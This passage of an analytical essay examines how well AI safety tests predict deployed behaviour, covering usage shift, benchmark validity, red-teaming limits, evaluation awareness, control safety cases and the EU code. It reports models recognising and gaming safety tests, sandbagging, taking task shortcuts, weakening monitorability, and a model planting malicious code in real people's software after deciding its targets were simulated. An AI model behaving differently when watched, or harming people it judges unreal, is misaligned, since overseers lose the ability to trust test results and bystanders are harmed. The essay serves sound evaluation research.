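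People also use a better model differently. They give it long jobs that the old model would have failed, so the old records contain few such jobs. This is the missing overlap described earlier for a test set without night images. Suppose a forecast based on the old records correctly predicts that a new model will misbehave in 10 of every 100,000 conversations of the familiar kind. After release, long unsupervised jobs make up 5% of its traffic, and it misbehaves in 1 in 100 of them. The overall rate is then about 60 in 100,000, six times the forecast.

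OpenAI met a version of this problem when it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It concluded that evaluations should match the length of real jobs as well as their mix, and built new tests from the failures it had seen. This is a good way to prevent repeats, but it works only after a failure has occurred. A developer could reduce the damage by releasing a model to a small share of users and measuring its behaviour on their requests before widening access, though this would still miss uses that take months to develop.

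### Capabilities in place of sites

The claim "This model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" is not specific to any deployment site. If it is true, it stays true wherever and however people use the model. This is the strongest argument for capability claims, and it explains why developers have based so many safety arguments on what a model cannot do.

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but showing that it cannot is harder because the claim covers every way of using the model. Repeated failures may only mean that the testers used it badly. Results can depend on the setup, which is everything around the model, such as its instructions, tools and memory. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's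 *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A team that had tried only the standard setup would have concluded that the model could not do almost a third of the test.

A general claim that a model is good at something is hard to apply because success depends on the task. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If a laboratory's work were nine tenths monitoring and one tenth serving code, the agents would succeed 74% of the time. With the proportions reversed, they would succeed 30% of the time. Calling the agents "good at AI research" doesn't distinguish between these laboratories, so a reader who wants to predict results has to specify a mix of tasks, which amounts to describing a deployment site.

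Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, have the same problem. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, for example by reusing questions from human exams, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. In one example, a mathematics exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy because students sit it without a calculator, so a high score would not show that a model can handle harder numbers. The exam represents only its own kind of question, as a hospital's archive represents only that hospital's patients, but people read the score as a measure of "mathematical reasoning".

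OpenAI now recommends that evaluators state whether they are testing a capability, a safeguard or a comparison between models, and report anything that could distort the result, such as a model that refuses the task or exploits a flaw in the scoring. This would prevent some misreadings. Setting the pass mark in advance would also help, because readers could then tell what result would refute a capability claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its latest model stays below a biological-risk threshold, but complains that readers cannot tell what result would have crossed it.

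### Leaving the claim to the deployer

In the case study in Lee and colleagues, a government department uses a language model to assess bids for contracts. The department has a defined task, known documents and identifiable staff. It can test the model on past bids and check whether officials notice its mistakes. Since the context is known, all the methods for local testing apply. For ordinary errors this seems the best of the four approaches, because the organisation that makes the claim about the use also knows the use.

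However, the department does not control the model. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update it without notice, so the version in use in June may not be the one the department tested in May. A contract can fix the version for a time, or require notice so that the department can repeat its tests. The department will also rarely see the training data, so it is hard to know whether that data included the test documents.

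Some harms are not any single deployer's responsibility to test for. A government department that uses a general-purpose model, for example, has no reason to test whether it could help somebody attack a power grid, and could not afford to. The developer of a public chatbot is also its deployer, so nobody else can vouch for the model. The EU's AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way. The developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that build on it, and anyone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider. But the new provider can't learn from the documentation how well the model does a job its developer never considered.

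### Worst-case testing

If a model's failure rate on the worst kind of input is at most r, its failure rate on any mix of inputs is also at most r, because an average can't exceed its largest component. A developer who knew the worst-case rate would need no information about usage to bound the model's overall failure rate. This bound is useful for harms that must almost never happen, and for deliberate attacks, because attackers choose their inputs and so make any average failure rate misleading.

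In practice, a developer knows only the worst input that its testers have found. Red teams, the people who try to make a system misbehave, search an enormous space of possible conversations, which grows as the system gains new tools. If a red team finds nothing, it has shown that failures are hard to find with its time and skill. This is useful evidence, especially if the team was better equipped than likely attackers, but it doesn't show that no input causes the failure.

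Worst-case results are also a poor guide to everyday behaviour. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the prompts that had caused trouble before predicted the direction of change barely better than chance. This doesn't make them a bad stress test, but a company that wants to know both how often its model lies to customers and whether a determined criminal can misuse it needs two different tests.

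### Models that recognise tests

All four approaches use tests, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently when tested. This is a representativeness problem because performance may depend on a feature, "being a test", that all test cases and no real cases have.

Williams and colleagues measured how visible this feature is by having one instance of GPT-5.2 read conversations produced by another and judge whether each was an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the second instance's written reasoning for statements that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for reasoning about how it was being overseen.

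| | Judged to be an evaluation | Suspected an alignment evaluation | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The results in the first column resemble those for the networks that identified which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and the cues were just as mundane, such as exam-style wording. As with the hospitals, the ability to recognise a test does not prove that the model uses that ability. On the mathematics questions, the judge identified nearly every test, but the model solving them never mentioned an alignment evaluation. The second row is encouraging for usage sampling, because simulated conversations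 looked no more like tests than real ones did.

Newer models seem to consider far more often that they might be in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility is weaker than believing it. The 96% also needs to be compared with the rate in real use, because if the model had the same thought equally often there, the thought could not help it behave differently in tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' rate of recognition rose from near zero to close to that of American models within months.

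Better evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed the model's internal features connected with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This is closer to the experiment with ink on moles than to a probe, because the researchers changed the cue and watched the result. However, suppressing a feature may also affect other parts of the model's processing.

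In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is serious. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, all of them among the 57% in which awareness played no part. If the other transcripts would otherwise have had the same rate, the overall rate without test awareness would be 3.5%. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in every one of them, it would be 45%. The true rate is probably much nearer the lower figure, but the published percentage alone can't show that.

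Training a model on cases that resemble a test can also make the test's results unrepresentative, even if the model never recognises the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models directly on situations like those in one of Anthropic's tests. Scores on that test improved, but behaviour in separate audits did not. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which was much less like the test, carried over better. A developer who reported only the improved test score would give a misleading picture of the model's behaviour elsewhere, as would a hospital that tests a model on its own archive.

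### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

A language model's response can depend on the purpose it infers for a test, whereas a pneumonia network's response to features that identify a hospital is fixed by training. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation substantially raised its success rate, and a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

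An informal experiment seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's share fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, so it revealed that the task was a test and also hinted at the test's purpose. The two results may therefore agree. However, peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

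The direction of the error is also less predictable than with hospital models. Shortcuts learned by hospital models usually inflate internal test results, but all six of Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose. A safety test can therefore make a model look worse than it is in use, so a developer can't correct for models recognizing the test by subtracting a few points from their scores.

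Collecting both positive and negative cases from every hospital can remedy hospital shortcuts, but that approach is hard to copy here. Safety testers want to see what a model does when it has a chance to steal a password or sabotage research. Such chances are common in tests and, one hopes, very rare in real use, so their presence is evidence of a test even without exam-style wording. The early COVID-19 datasets had a similar flaw, but here nobody can ethically correct it by creating real opportunities for serious harm.

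A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, and may harm real people as a result. In a security test by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. This seems right, because a model that behaves badly whenever it believes nothing is real will sometimes do so when the situation is real.

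Newer Claude models attacked less in these replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both changed together from one model to the next, as patients and scanners do between hospitals, so the attack rates alone cannot show which was responsible. Researchers may also find it harder to tell from the models' reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow AI agents to be monitored are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

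### How safety case sketches connect tests to deployment

Since 2024, researchers have published outlines of safety cases for the most capable models. They try to make the test at least as demanding as deployment, so that results in deployment will be no worse, and rarely claim that the two closely match. In the earlier notation, with R now standing for the rate of harm, they replace |R(D) − R(P)| ≤ ε with R(P) ≤ R(D). This allows the test to differ from any real site, as long as it is not less demanding.

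*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this to cyberattacks. It derives simpler test tasks from the ways a model could help an attacker, and argues that a model which fails these tasks could not manage the real attack. This holds only if testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would, and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how easily a test setup can fall short of that. The model must also try its best, because one that recognised the test and held back could fail the simpler tasks and still manage the real attack.

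Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) deal with this more directly in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. They imagine an agent that works inside an AI company and might leak its secrets. A red team makes the agent attack as effectively as possible, and the developers measure how often the safeguards stop it, so the agent's own intentions during the test matter much less. But the case still rests on three claims: that the red team has drawn out the agent's full ability, that the safeguards work at least as well in deployment, and that the developers extrapolate cautiously from the tests to deployment. The second claim is the earlier fourth premise applied to the safeguards instead of the model. It is easier to support because the company's own offices are a defined site.

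In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss models that deceive their developers. They acknowledge that nobody has yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions their arguments need.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineers at the University of York, make a broader criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say that these safety cases treat a model as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at release. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and for which the tests before release are only one part of the argument. They also criticise a cyber safety case that uses evidence as direct support for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument connecting the test results to deployment.

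Their alternative covers a model's whole life. For each hazard, such as help with weapons or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, the case would describe what the developers did during training, at release and afterwards. An advantage that Feakins and colleagues don't stress is that some of these measures work whether or not the model recognises a test. Removing dangerous material from the training data leaves the model with less dangerous knowledge, and monitoring after release shows how it behaves in real use.

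The comparison with engines is less helpful for estimating risk. Engineers know a good deal about how a blade's thickness affects its chance of breaking, but nobody can yet calculate how a change in a language model's training affects its chance of deceiving a user. Developers therefore still have to test the finished model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well here. Their critique is a strong reason to add evidence from development and use, but it doesn't offer a replacement for the inference from tests.

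### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to developers of models that may pose systemic risks, roughly the most capable ones. Signatories agree that their evaluations will have external validity, meaning that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. They must try to prevent a model from deceiving its evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly. Their evaluations must also match the setups, including tools, that attackers could realistically build and that ordinary users are likely to have.

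The code sets no tolerance for the difference between test and deployment, so two teams that tested the same model under it could still reach different conclusions. It also does not prescribe an experiment for checking whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. A signatory could meet the requirement convincingly by running the same cases with and without signs of a test, and by comparing its forecasts with real usage after release, as Williams and colleagues did.

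The code also calls for developers to report how people have used a model and how they expect it to be used, which restores a little of the first premise. Developers must explain why they consider the remaining risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For a general-purpose model, those conditions should include changes in usage. A developer might write that its explanation no longer holds if unsupervised jobs longer than a day exceed 5% of traffic, or if the model gains access to a new kind of tool. Both changes are easy to measure, even if the developer did not foresee what the jobs would be.
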